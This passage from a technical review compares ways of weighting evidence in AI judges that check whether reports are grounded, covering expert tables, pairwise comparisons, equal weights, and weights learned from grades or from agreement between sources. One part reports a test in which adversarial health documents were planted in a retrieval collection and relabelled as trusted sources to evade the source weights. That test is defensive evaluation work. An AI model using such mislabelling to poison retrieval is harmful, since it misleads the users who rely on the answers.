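The score also falls to 0 if the site fully discloses its commission, even though its stake in the sale is unchanged. So the index measures how easily a reader could mistake an interested source for a neutral one. That makes it unsuitable as an evidence weight, and Zhou and colleagues present it only as a priority for review. They point out that an interested source can still be right, and they keep the check on provenance separate from the check on whether a page supports a claim. A page can pass, go to a person for review, drop out of the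 evidence, or stay in with the source's interest stated next to the claim, as in "according to a site that earns commission on sales".

In a pilot, two reviewers rated 200 web pages, ten for each of 20 queries, and could score 186 of them. The share of pages scoring 0.50 or more was 55.3% for both product recommendations and software comparisons, 23.9% for politics, and 19.6% for health, finance and local services. Each page had only one reviewer, so the pilot did not test whether other reviewers would give similar ratings.

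Zhou and colleagues then averaged the scores for each query, giving higher-ranked pages more weight. Only two of the 20 queries, both about products, met their threshold of an average of at least 0.50 and at least two pages scoring 0.50 or higher. Dropping every page at or above 0.50 would have kept 61.7% of the evidence, weighted by rank. They have not yet tested whether any of this improves answers. Their larger trial, with 400 constructed queries and 20,000 synthetic results, can be used to estimate a reviewer's workload but provides little evidence about the real web, because they adjusted it to match the pilot's averages.

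### Should only the thresholds vary?

One could argue that most of these differences should disappear once people say exactly what they mean, because how strongly evidence supports a claim doesn't depend on where the judge is deployed. If two deployments weight a claim differently, the people running them must be interpreting it differently or be willing to run different risks. On this view, a developer should write each claim out in full, use the same weights everywhere, and let customers change only the thresholds.

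People weight the same evidence differently, but that alone doesn't answer the objection. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026) models the weight of each piece of evidence as proportional to exp(β·x + u), where x, between 0 and 1, is how easily others can check it, u covers its other merits, and β is how much the person cares about checking. Suppose a log has an x of 0.9, an engineer's hunch has an x of 0.2, and their other merits are equal. Someone with a β of 2 gives the log about four times the weight of the hunch, while someone with a β of 0 weights them equally.

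This describes how a bank and a games studio might come to disagree, but Takahashi does not argue that every such choice is equally good. If the bank prefers logs because its auditors insist on them, it can enforce that requirement directly by refusing any report whose diagnosis cites no log. Lowering GSAR's weight for inference would be a bad substitute because it can let unsupported guesses through.

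The objection is right about costs, provided "thresholds" includes separate ones for the claims that matter most. It is also right about rules, as long as the claim names the rule. Leaving a model to work out which rule applies is risky, as Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *CrossLex* with 6,149 questions on the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

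When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 98.3% of the time. When the models had to match each jurisdiction to its conclusion from a shared list, GPT-5.6 got the whole set right 43.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 86.9%. Some of that drop is due to the harder format. But even with one named jurisdiction, both models' citations scored about 60 out of 100 against the correct legal sources, so they often cited the wrong sources for a right answer.

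A source's stake in a claim justifies different weights in two deployments only if the judge can't set a separate weight for each combination of claim and source. A password manager's manufacturer has the same stake in "this is the best password manager" whether a help desk or a purchasing department asks. But a judge like GSAR has one weight for each type of evidence, which has to be a compromise between questions on which a source is neutral and questions on which it has a stake. A help desk mostly asks how products work and a purchasing department mostly asks which to buy, so the best compromise differs between them.

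Reliability is the one reason that the objection leaves largely unaffected, because writing the diabetes claim out in full doesn't fill the gaps in the second clinic's lists. Someone who holds the objection could correctly reply that the state of the lists is itself evidence, and that two judges with this information would weight the claim by the same rule. But the judge's input usually shows only that the list has no entry for diabetes, and a local weight makes up for the missing information. If a clinic audited its lists and gave the judge the results, the same rule could work for both clinics, though it would still produce a lower weight at the second.

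## How well do weights set by experts work?

Experts can set weights without grading any reports, and users can inspect and dispute those weights. For example, a clinic that knows its problem lists are incomplete can immediately lower the weight of a missing entry. It is harder to show that expert-set weights improve a judge. The direct tests are small, and decades of research on prediction suggest that experts are better at choosing which factors to consider than at weighting them.

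### From knowledge to numbers

The simplest method is to write a table that gives each type of source a number, as Kamelhar did for GSAR. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) does this for websites, with credibility scores from 0.4 to 1.0. Its system predicts whether a statement can be checked, a step that comes before deciding whether it is true. The system ranks passages from a web search by 0.6 times their similarity to the statement plus 0.4 times the site's credibility, then gives the top three to a language model.

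On COVID-19 tweets, this gave an F1 score of 0.857, the same as using the search engine's own top three results. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system flags the wrong items or misses the right ones. On sentences from political debates, the system scored 0.695, while using three random passages gave 0.693. The credibility table therefore added almost nothing, although credibility may matter little for this task.

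*VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) rates individual studies rather than types of source. A language model runs up to 11 checks on a medical paper, such as whether participant numbers agree across sections and whether the authors justified their sample size. A pass scores 1, an uncertain result 0.5 and a fail 0, and the paper's quality score is the average over the checks that apply. Experts' knowledge goes into choosing the checks, which are all weighted equally.

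The system then reduces each paper's quality mark if its text repeats earlier evidence. It adds up the results separately for papers that support the claim (H_S), refute it (H_R) or do neither (H_N), and converts the following log-odds into a score between 0 and 1:

log((H_S + λ) / (H_R + λ)) − α·log(1 + H_N)

Here λ and α are constants. Suppose two supporting papers have marks of 0.9 and 0.8, one refuting paper has 0.5, and nothing is neutral or repeated. Without λ, the odds are 1.7 to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.77. Equal weights would give odds of 2 to 1 and a score of 0.67.

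Mohole and colleagues tested the system on 100 claims from retracted papers, using four collections of evidence. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for valid and invalid claims, was between 0.53 and 0.65, at least 0.10 above the best rival on every collection. But there were about 20 invalid claims for each valid one, so a judge that rejected every claim would score about 0.49, better than most of the rivals' scores. On one collection, removing the whole evidence score cut the system's F1 from 0.59 to 0.37. Mohole and colleagues did not test the system with equal marks for all papers, so the checklist's own contribution is unknown.

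### A worked comparison matrix

An expert may struggle to say why inference deserves a weight of 0.60 rather than 0.50, but find it easy to say that a sensor reading is more trustworthy than a runbook. In 1977 the mathematician Thomas Saaty published a way to turn such comparisons into weights. For each pair of items, the expert says how many times as much the first should count as the second.

Suppose an engineer says that a reading should count 3 times as much as a runbook, a runbook 2 times as much as an inference, and a reading 5 times as much as an inference. Each entry below compares the row with the column:

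| | Reading | Runbook | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Runbook | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Inference | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The answers are slightly inconsistent, since 3 times 2 is 6, not 5. Saaty's method finds the weights w that satisfy A·w = λ_max·w, where A is the matrix and λ_max its largest eigenvalue, so multiplying the matrix by the weights scales them all by the same number. With three items, a quicker way to get the same weights is to take the cube root of the product of each row's entries and divide it by the sum of the cube roots. The row products are 15, 2/3 and 1/10, their cube roots are 2.466, 0.874 and 0.464, and the weights are 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122.

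λ_max equals the number of items when the answers are perfectly consistent. Here there are three items and λ_max is 3.004. Saaty's consistency index is (λ_max − 3) / (3 − 1), or about 0.002. Dividing it by the average index for random matrices of this size (0.58) gives a consistency ratio of 0.003, below the usual limit of 0.10. If the engineer had instead said that an inference should count twice as much as a reading, the three answers would be circular and the ratio would be 0.63, but the method would still produce weights of 0.38, 0.29 and 0.33. The ratio detects contradictions, but an engineer whose answers are wrong and consistent would easily pass.

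The wording of the question matters too. The engineer's weights, rescaled so that a reading counts 1.00, are 0.35 for a runbook and 0.19 for an inference. With an inference weight that low, GSAR would send the five-claim incident report with both bad claims in it. The cause would be that the engineer answered a question about trust, but the formula uses the answer as a measure of importance. To get suitable weights, the question would have to be how serious it is when a claim of each type lacks support.

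### Comparisons made by a language model

GSAR's eight evidence types would need 28 comparisons, which one engineer could make in an afternoon, but repeating them would be a lot of work if the weights must change with every question. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model make the comparisons. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), is for judges that mark an answer against a list of criteria, and it weights each criterion by its importance. In one of their examples, equal weights let an answer that names the wrong capital of France beat a correct one, because the wrong answer also has a heading and a friendly closing.

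For each pair of criteria, the model picks the one that matters more for the user's question, or neither. ICW runs each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treats the two criteria as equal unless the answers agree. Every preference enters the comparison matrix as the same fixed ratio, so the model doesn't have to estimate how much more important one criterion is. If the matrix's consistency ratio is too high, the model compares all the pairs again, given its earlier reasons, and ICW keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent. ICW then uses Saaty's method to compute the weights from the matrix.

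Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six benchmarks made up of pairs of answers with a known preference. All methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts on them, so only the weights differed. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with GPT-4.1 setting the weights:

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model assigns numbers directly | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
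| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| RM-Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.762 |

ICW gains 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. The paper's headline figure of 5.79% is the largest of these gains in relative terms. Asking the same model for numbers directly made little difference and sometimes hurt, which supports the idea that comparing two things is easier than rating many at once.

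Some of the gain may come from correcting for overlapping criteria rather than from judging importance, since a rival method that mainly reduces the weight of overlapping criteria came within 0.3 points of ICW on two benchmarks. An incident judge could have the same overlap problem if three claims restate one log line. Yang and colleagues also chose the fixed ratio and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate the results, although accuracy varied little across ratios of 2 or more.

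They acknowledge that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge to judge which criteria matter, and they suggest adding comparisons from experts. A company's internal runbooks are probably harder still, because a general model cannot have learned which ones the staff follow.

### Ten queries about health

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested a hand-written table of source weights. It applied the weights in the search step, which determines what evidence a model or judge sees. The system finds the 15 documents most similar to a query, multiplies each document's similarity by the weight of its source type, and keeps the five documents with the highest results.

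| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

These weights are strong enough that a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.30 outranks an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.90, scoring 0.285 to the post's 0.27.

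The collection had 120 health documents. Ten were adversarial documents, which the researchers had written to resemble the queries while making false or misleading medical claims. All ten carried the label "AI-generated" or "user-generated". The test used ten queries, two on each of five topics such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. The weights raised Precision@5, the share of the top five documents that are relevant, from 0.48 to 0.72. Across the ten queries, relevant documents filled 36 of the 50 places instead of 24.

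However, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon counted a document as relevant if it matched the topic, regardless of its source. The gain therefore shows that highly rated documents in this collection were more often on topic, but not that they were more accurate, which is the usual reason for preferring them.

The adversarial documents are a better test of that, and the weights did little there. Their share of the top five fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14. Four queries improved, four stayed the same and two got worse, and every query still returned at least one adversarial document. One reason a query can get worse is that reranking considers 15 documents instead of five, so an adversarial post labelled user-generated can move up from further down the list and overtake a harmless document of unknown origin, which has a lower weight.

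Ten queries are too few to show whether a change of two documents is real. The paper reports no significance test, but its results for each query allow a rough one. A 95% confidence interval for the change in the adversarial share runs from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.07. If other queries vary as much as these, a study would need about 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.04. Even that estimate assumes the queries are independent, but here each topic supplied two.

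The researchers also tried three versions of the table on four of the queries. Without weights, precision on these queries was 0.50. It was 0.55 when the highest and lowest weights differed by 0.25, and 0.80 when they differed by either 0.65, as in the original table, or 0.89. The four queries have only 20 places in total, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 amounts to one document. The results suggest that the exact weights may stop mattering once the gaps between them are wide enough, but there are too few results to establish this.

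Expert-set weights depend on correct source labels. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave adversarial documents the labels of more trusted sources, the weights were less effective at keeping them out. Anyone who knows the table of weights can try this by presenting a false article as peer-reviewed.

An optional step changes the weights after each query. It adds 0.05·δ to a source type's weight, where δ is 0.3 if the researchers expected that type to be relevant, −0.5 if the document is adversarial and −0.1 otherwise. Over the ten queries, the government weight rose from 0.90 to 0.995 and the peer-reviewed weight reached its upper limit of 1.00. The researchers point out that this feedback came from ground-truth labels, which a working system would not have.

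Even with perfect feedback, the test apparently never applied the penalty for adversarial documents, which is the most important case, because the weights for AI-generated and user-generated documents did not change at all. The paper also calls the weights stable by a standard that is too loose, an average change below 0.01. Each increase is only 0.015, so the average change would be 0.0075 even if four of the eight weights rose after every query.

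### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the best-known argument against fine-tuned weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, brought together five studies in which people predicted an outcome from several measurements. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the actual outcomes:

| What people predicted | People's own predictions | Weights inferred from those predictions | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
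|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

A formula with weights inferred from people's predictions did better than the people, presumably because it applied their policy consistently. But equal weights beat the inferred weights in all five studies, and random weights did about as well as the inferred ones on average. The random weights still used some expert knowledge, since every measurement had to count in the right direction. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking relevant measurements but bad at combining them.

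This evidence about a table like GSAR's is indirect, because nobody in these studies wrote down a set of weights, and the judges in the two studies of grades were students. Still, it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that 0.60 works better than 1.00.

Equal weights do well partly because many sets of weights give nearly the same answer. If X and Y are uncorrelated measurements on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the larger weight is on a different measurement in each. By the same calculation, a sum of eight uncorrelated measurements with GSAR's default weights would have a correlation of 0.98 with an unweighted sum.

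A shift that affects all scores equally leaves the correlation unchanged, but it can still push a GSAR report below a fixed threshold. The averaging argument also doesn't apply to the reranking study. Each document there has only one source weight, so nothing averages out, and the ratio between two documents' weights can decide which comes first.

The other reason is that fitting weights to data introduces error. Dawes reports that an analyst needs as many as 15 to 20 cases per measurement before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. For GSAR's eight weights, that would mean 120 to 160 graded reports. In a 1975 mathematical analysis, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found that equal weights can outperform fitted ones when samples are small and do only slightly worse in many other situations. Fitted weights did clearly better than equal ones in the study of neurosis and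 psychosis, which had 861 patients and 11 measurements.

Economists have found the same with combined forecasts. A simple average often beats carefully optimised weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the name to Stock and Watson. If an analyst gives forecast y₁ an estimated weight ŵ and forecast y₂ the weight 1 − ŵ, uncertainty about ŵ adds var(ŵ)·var(y₁ − y₂) to the variance of the combined forecast, according to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026).

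A small example shows how quickly error in the estimated weight cancels the benefit. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight for the first is 0.6, which gives a combined error variance of 0.600, while equal weights give 0.625, so the analyst can gain at most 0.025. The variance of the difference between the forecasts is 2.5, so the gain disappears once var(ŵ) reaches 0.01, a standard error of 0.1. With normally distributed errors, getting below that takes roughly 23 past forecasts from each source, even in this simplest case with only one weight to estimate.

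A more powerful method may not help much. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two forecasting models beat their plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give an exact condition for equal weights to be best: the variance of a forecast's errors, plus their covariances with the errors of all the other forecasts, must come to the same total for every forecast. In their data on US stock returns, the condition nearly held for forecasts one month ahead, and a blend of equal and fitted weights did best. For forecasts 12 and 24 months ahead, fitted weights did best.

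In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, an October 2026 review, Lin, Hou and colleagues say that equal weights can outperform estimated weights when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences in importance. They add that research does not show that simple weights generally do better in unfamiliar settings. When the true differences are large, as they are between a well-kept problem list and a neglected one, equal weights discard useful information.

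### When experts' scales disagree

Experts often give the same source very different weights. The reranking study's table gives government sources 0.90 and established news 0.75, while Li and Zubiaga put Reuters, the BBC and Wikipedia in their top category, above government sites. The reranking table has no row for Wikipedia, but since volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, they could reasonably count as user-generated content, which gets 0.40.

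In a 1999 *JAMA* study, Jüni and colleagues measured how much such differences matter in medicine. They took 17 trials comparing two forms of the blood thinner heparin for preventing clots after surgery, and used 25 quality scales to sort the trials into high and low quality. Then they checked whether the newer form, low-molecular-weight heparin, still did better in each group.

With 12 of the scales, the high-quality and low-quality trials gave similar results. With six others, the newer drug was significantly better only in the low-quality trials, which would lead a careful reader to attribute its advantage to poor research. With the remaining seven, only the high-quality trials showed an advantage. Although the patients and trials were the same throughout, the estimated risk of a clot on the newer drug, relative to the older one, ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 in the high-quality trials, depending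 on the scale.

The total scores were not significantly associated with the size of the drug's effect, but one individual item was. Trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew which drug the patient had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average (confidence interval 1% to 57%). Jüni and colleagues recommended examining such features one at a time instead of adding them up.

Assendelft, Koes and colleagues, who created one of the scales, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000) that the study had used a 1990 version of their list, which they had since changed. Using the old version may have been unfair to their list, but an update to one scale doesn't explain why six others could support one conclusion and seven the opposite.

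A more likely explanation is that the scales measured different things. *Quality of studies included* notes that many contain items unrelated to whether a result is valid, such as whether the researchers calculated the sample size they needed. That calculation concerns precision, but it is one of VERIRAG's 11 checks. Individual items can also be unreliable. The same source cites an analysis of 276 trials that found no association between the treatment's effect and either double blinding or concealed allocation, two standard signs of quality.

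Dawes found that weights hardly matter, but he compared different weights, all with the correct sign, for the same measurements, whereas the heparin scales disagreed about what to measure. This difference helps to reconcile his finding with the heparin study. Jüni and colleagues also split the trials into two groups, so a small difference in score could move a trial from one group to the other, and with only 17 trials, a few such moves could change the result. For a grounding judge, experts' time is therefore probably better spent defining the evidence types and checking that claims get the right one than debating whether a weight should be 0.60 or 0.70.

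If people still disagree about weights, it can help to separate what they value from what they know. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides had brought in ballistics experts to defend a particular bullet. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal and found a bullet that was both more effective and less likely to injure than the one in use. The city council accepted it. The ratings mattered more than the weights, because they showed that all but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

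## How are weights learned, and what do they learn?

Learning weights from data still requires human judgement, because people have to choose the standard that the method learns from. That standard can be grades that people gave to whole reports, the answers on which most sources agree, or labels that show where the judge's verdicts were right. Weights learned from different standards measure different things, and they don't necessarily show how often a kind of evidence is correct.

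### Fitting weights to human grades

Suppose people grade a set of incident reports from 0 to 1. Let g_r be the grade of report r and S_r(w) its GSAR score under the weights w. A common way to fit the weights is to search for those that minimise a loss function, which adds up how far the scores are from the grades:

L(w) = sum over r of (g_r − S_r(w))²

Only the ratios between weights matter, so a team could hold the weight for tool output at 1 and fit the other seven.

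If only the inference weight w varies, the five-claim incident report scores 2.80 / (2.80 + 1.5w). One grader might give the report 0.4 because the guess about a runaway job could lead an engineer to kill the wrong process. An inference weight of 2.8 reproduces this grade. Another grader might give it 0.9 because the measurements are right, and a weight of about 0.21 reproduces that grade. The weights differ only because the first grader considered the same two bad inferences more serious.

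Fitting the weights avoids the mistake of lowering the inference weight to make the judge strict, since a strict grader's marks produce a high inference weight. But a weight of 2.8 doesn't mean that inferences are 2.8 times as reliable as readings.

The weights can't change the score of a report that is fully supported or whose claims are all of one type, so many graded reports would add nothing to the fit. Kamelhar's ordinary FEVER summaries would be nearly useless for fitting the weights. A graded set has to include reports in which some types of claim have support and others don't.

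Evidence types that seldom appear get poorly determined weights. In ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated predictors, the standard error of a weight is

σ / √(sum of (x − x̄)²)

where σ is the typical gap between a grade and the fitted score, x is the amount of that evidence type in a report, and x̄ is its average. Suppose x is 1 if a report contains a claim of the type and 0 if not. In 200 reports, the sum is 50 for a type that appears in half of them and 3.92 for a type that appears in four, so the rare type's standard error is about 3.6 times as large. GSAR's formula isn't linear, but it has the same problem. If only four reports rely on the absence of a signal, one unusual grade could change that weight a great deal.

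### When graders reward novelty

Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) used human grades to fit the checklist weights in *HelloBench*, a test of long answers, summaries and stories. Five university students marked texts by four language models on a checklist, in steps of 0.25 from 0 to 1, and then gave each text an overall score from 0 to 10. For each kind of task, the researchers used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the overall scores. They set a minimum of 0.5 for each weight and rescaled them to add up to 100. When the test is used, GPT-4o fills in the checklist and its marks are combined using these weights.

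On summaries by seven models, the weighted scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human scores, compared with 0.26 for a plain average of the checklist. Asking GPT-4o for an overall score without a checklist gave only 0.08. The learned weights helped somewhat, although 0.32 is still weak. The comparison may also overstate their benefit, since the texts used to fit them came from four of the same seven models.

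For questions about health, the weights came out as follows:

| Checklist question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Is everything relevant to the question? | 14.4 |
| Is everything factually correct? | 9.0 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 9.1 |
| Is it interesting or novel? | 20.4 |
| Is it rich and detailed? | 13.1 |
| Does it read as if a person wrote it? | 13.6 |
| Is it flawless? | 20.4 |

Factual correctness had the lowest weight, less than half that of novelty. Novelty and sounding human both outweighed correctness in all ten subject areas, including health and science.

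The students may have enjoyed novel answers more than accurate ones. Or they may have been unable to spot medical errors, so that their marks for correctness were partly guesses, and noise in a predictor usually pulls its fitted weight towards zero. The question about flawlessness may also have absorbed some of the effect of factual mistakes. The regression can't separate these explanations. A judge with these weights would reproduce the students' overall scores, including the effects of any mistakes they missed.

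HelloBench also has very small groups. Its "curriculum development" tasks came from four prompts, so the researchers fitted six weights to 16 texts. The weights for readability and factual correctness are both exactly 5.83, the lowest of the six, which suggests that they reflect the minimum rather than the grades. "Explanation" had two prompts, or eight texts for six weights.

### Tuning weights to separate good answers from bad

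Squared error penalises a judge for using a different scale from the graders, even if it puts every report in the right order. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, instead tune weights to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Their system combines several hallucination detectors. Some compare repeated answers to the same question, some use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, and some ask a language model whether the answer is right. Each detector k gives a confidence score s_k from 0 to 1, and the combined score is

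s = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_K·s_K

where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The tuning program uses a graded set of answers to search for the weights with the highest ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. It then picks a threshold. Alternatively, it can choose the weights and threshold together to maximise F1. This suits a team that will use the score only to pass or block answers, because the weights are then tuned for that decision.

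Bouchard and Chauhan tested the method on six sets of 1,000 questions, scoring only answers left out of the tuning. For answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, the tuned combination came first or second by ROC-AUC on four of the six sets. By F1, it beat the best single detector from each family on one set (grade-school mathematics, 0.62 to 0.58), tied on two and lost on three. The largest loss was on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where it scored 0.49 against the best detector's 0.53.

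The comparison favors the single detectors, because it picks the best one for each set after seeing the results. A team without graded answers wouldn't know which to pick, and the rankings changed considerably from one set to the next. Still, the results are clearer evidence that tuning can protect against a poor choice of detector than that it beats a good one. The main comparison also leaves out the detectors' plain average, which research on forecasting suggests would be harder to beat. When Bouchard and Chauhan instead fitted the combination by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, it did worse than most of the single detectors.

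### Trusting the sources that agree

Grading takes a lot of work, so some methods avoid it by comparing sources with one another. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several clinicians who had assessed the same patients, without knowing any patient's true condition. A clinician who often disagrees with the apparent consensus probably makes more errors, so giving that clinician less influence probably brings the consensus closer to the truth. Computer scientists later applied similar reasoning to websites that contradict each other and called it truth discovery.

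RA-RAG, from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brings the idea to AI systems that search for documents. It adapts a 2014 method by Hongwei Li and Bin Yu for combining labels from crowd workers. The procedure has these steps:

1. Give each of the N sources a weight of 1.
2. Have a language model answer a set of questions from each source separately, or reply "I don't know" if the source has no answer.
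3. For each question, group answers with the same meaning, add up the weights behind each group and take the heaviest as correct.
4. Estimate each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring every "I don't know".
5. Set each source's weight to N times its reliability, minus 1.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the weights stop changing or the loop reaches a set limit.

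The rescaling in step 5 corrects for lucky guesses. If a question has N possible answers, a source that guesses at random is right 1/N of the time, and the rescaling gives it a weight of 0. A source that is right less often than that gets a negative weight.

Suppose a company has a service catalogue, a wiki and a runbook, and asks them four questions about a database:

| Question | Catalogue | Wiki | Runbook |
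|---|---|---|---|
| Which port does it use? | 5432 | 5432 | 5432 |
| Which team owns it? | Payments | Billing | Payments |
| Where does it run? | Dublin | Frankfurt | Dublin |
| When does the backup start? | 02:00 | 04:00 | Don't know |

In the first vote, Payments and Dublin win by two to one and the backup time is a tie. Suppose the program happens to pick 04:00. The catalogue matches 3 of 4 winners, the wiki 2 of 4 and the runbook 3 of 3. With N = 3, their weights become 1.25, 0.50 and 2.00. In the second vote, 02:00 wins by 1.25 to 0.50, which corrects the earlier choice. The catalogue now matches all 4 winners and its weight rises to 2.00, while the wiki matches only 1 of 4 and drops to −0.25. A third vote changes nothing, so the loop stops.

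Now suppose that whoever wrote the runbook copied all four answers from the wiki, which was out of date, and only the catalogue is right. Billing, Frankfurt and 04:00 all win the first vote by two to one. The wiki and the runbook get perfect records and weights of 2.00. The catalogue gets −0.25, so its support for an answer counts against that answer. Repeating the loop doesn't help, because the next vote is even more lopsided. Someone who knew about the copying could count the two documents as one source, which would turn three of the four votes into ties and at least show that the company has no basis for choosing between the answers.

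Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on artificial sources with known reliability, using 200 questions to estimate the weights and 1,400 to test them. In one test, some of the nine sources were right only 10% of the time and the rest 90% of the time. Plain majority voting became much less accurate with more than four unreliable sources, while RA-RAG remained fairly accurate with as many as seven. RA-RAG's accuracy must have depended on the unreliable sources sometimes disagreeing with each other. If all seven had given the same false answer to every question, the loop would have raised their weights, just as it did for the copied runbook.

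They also tried to estimate how often three real sources were right, by checking each source's claims against the top 20 results on Google News:

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These are good estimates for a method that needs no labels, but many news outlets had covered the claims. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against. The problem is likely to be worse in incident work, because a company usually has one set of metrics for a machine and one runbook for a service. If nothing else covers the same question, the method has no second source to compare with the first.

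### Weighting verdicts by how dependable they are

A weight can allow for the judge's own mistakes instead of for differences between sources. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method for judges that mark an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. For a grounding judge, each criterion would be whether the evidence supports a particular claim.

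The method asks the same model about each criterion in six different wordings, and the majority decides the verdict. Let d be the share of the six replies that disagree with the verdict, which is 0 if they are unanimous and 1/3 if they split four to two. The method turns d into a weight by comparing it with about 2,000 earlier judgments that already have correct labels. For each of those n judgments, it calculates an error e, the share of the six replies that disagreed with the correct label. The weight is then

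(1 + number of earlier judgments with e ≥ d) / (n + 1)

Suppose n is 1,999 and 299 of the earlier judgments had an error of at least 1/3. A verdict with a four-to-two split then gets a weight of 300 / 2,000, or 0.15. The better the model did on the labelled judgments, the more a split vote reduces the weight, because a split is then more unusual. The final score is the total weight of the criteria that pass divided by the total weight of all criteria.

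This approach comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives guarantees without assuming a particular distribution of errors. If the labelled judgments are representative of new ones, at most 10% of new verdicts will be both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less. Pan and colleagues point out that there is no matching guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights. Because every earlier error is at least 0, a unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1, even when the model has misread a log in the same way under all six wordings.

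Pan and colleagues used five benchmarks in which people had marked the better of two answers. The table shows how often the better answer scored higher when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge:

| Benchmark | Equal weights, one wording | Equal weights, six wordings | Conformal weights, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.802 |
| ResearchQA | 0.633 | 0.645 | 0.698 |
| RM-Bench | 0.729 | 0.736 | 0.792 |
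| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.810 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 0.625 | 0.682 | 0.759 |

The difference between the last two columns is the fairest test of the weights, because asking six times can help by itself. Across all five benchmarks and three judge models, the weights added between 1.3 and 7.7 percentage points. They also improved training. When Pan and colleagues used the scores as rewards for a small model, Qwen 3 8B, its win rate on a test of difficult requests was 76.5%, compared with 61.9% when the rewards used equal weights and one wording.

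This is better evidence for learned weights than either HelloBench or the tuned detectors provide, because the gain appeared with every judge on every benchmark and the labelled judgments came from a separate collection. But choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether a report is safe to send, and for that second task the formula has the same weakness as GSAR's. If four claims pass unanimously and a fifth fails by four votes to two, the report scores 0.80 with equal weights. Giving the doubtful verdict a weight of 0.15 raises the score to 4 / 4.15, or 0.96, only because the judge was unsure whether the fifth claim had support.

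### Experts and data on the same medical trials

Medical researchers have compared expert-set adjustments directly with ones learned from data. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, some of which have flaws that may exaggerate a treatment's benefit. One remedy is to estimate each trial's bias as an average μ with a standard deviation σ. In the simplest version, the analyst subtracts μ from the trial's result and gives the trial a weight proportional to

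1 / (s² + τ² + σ²)

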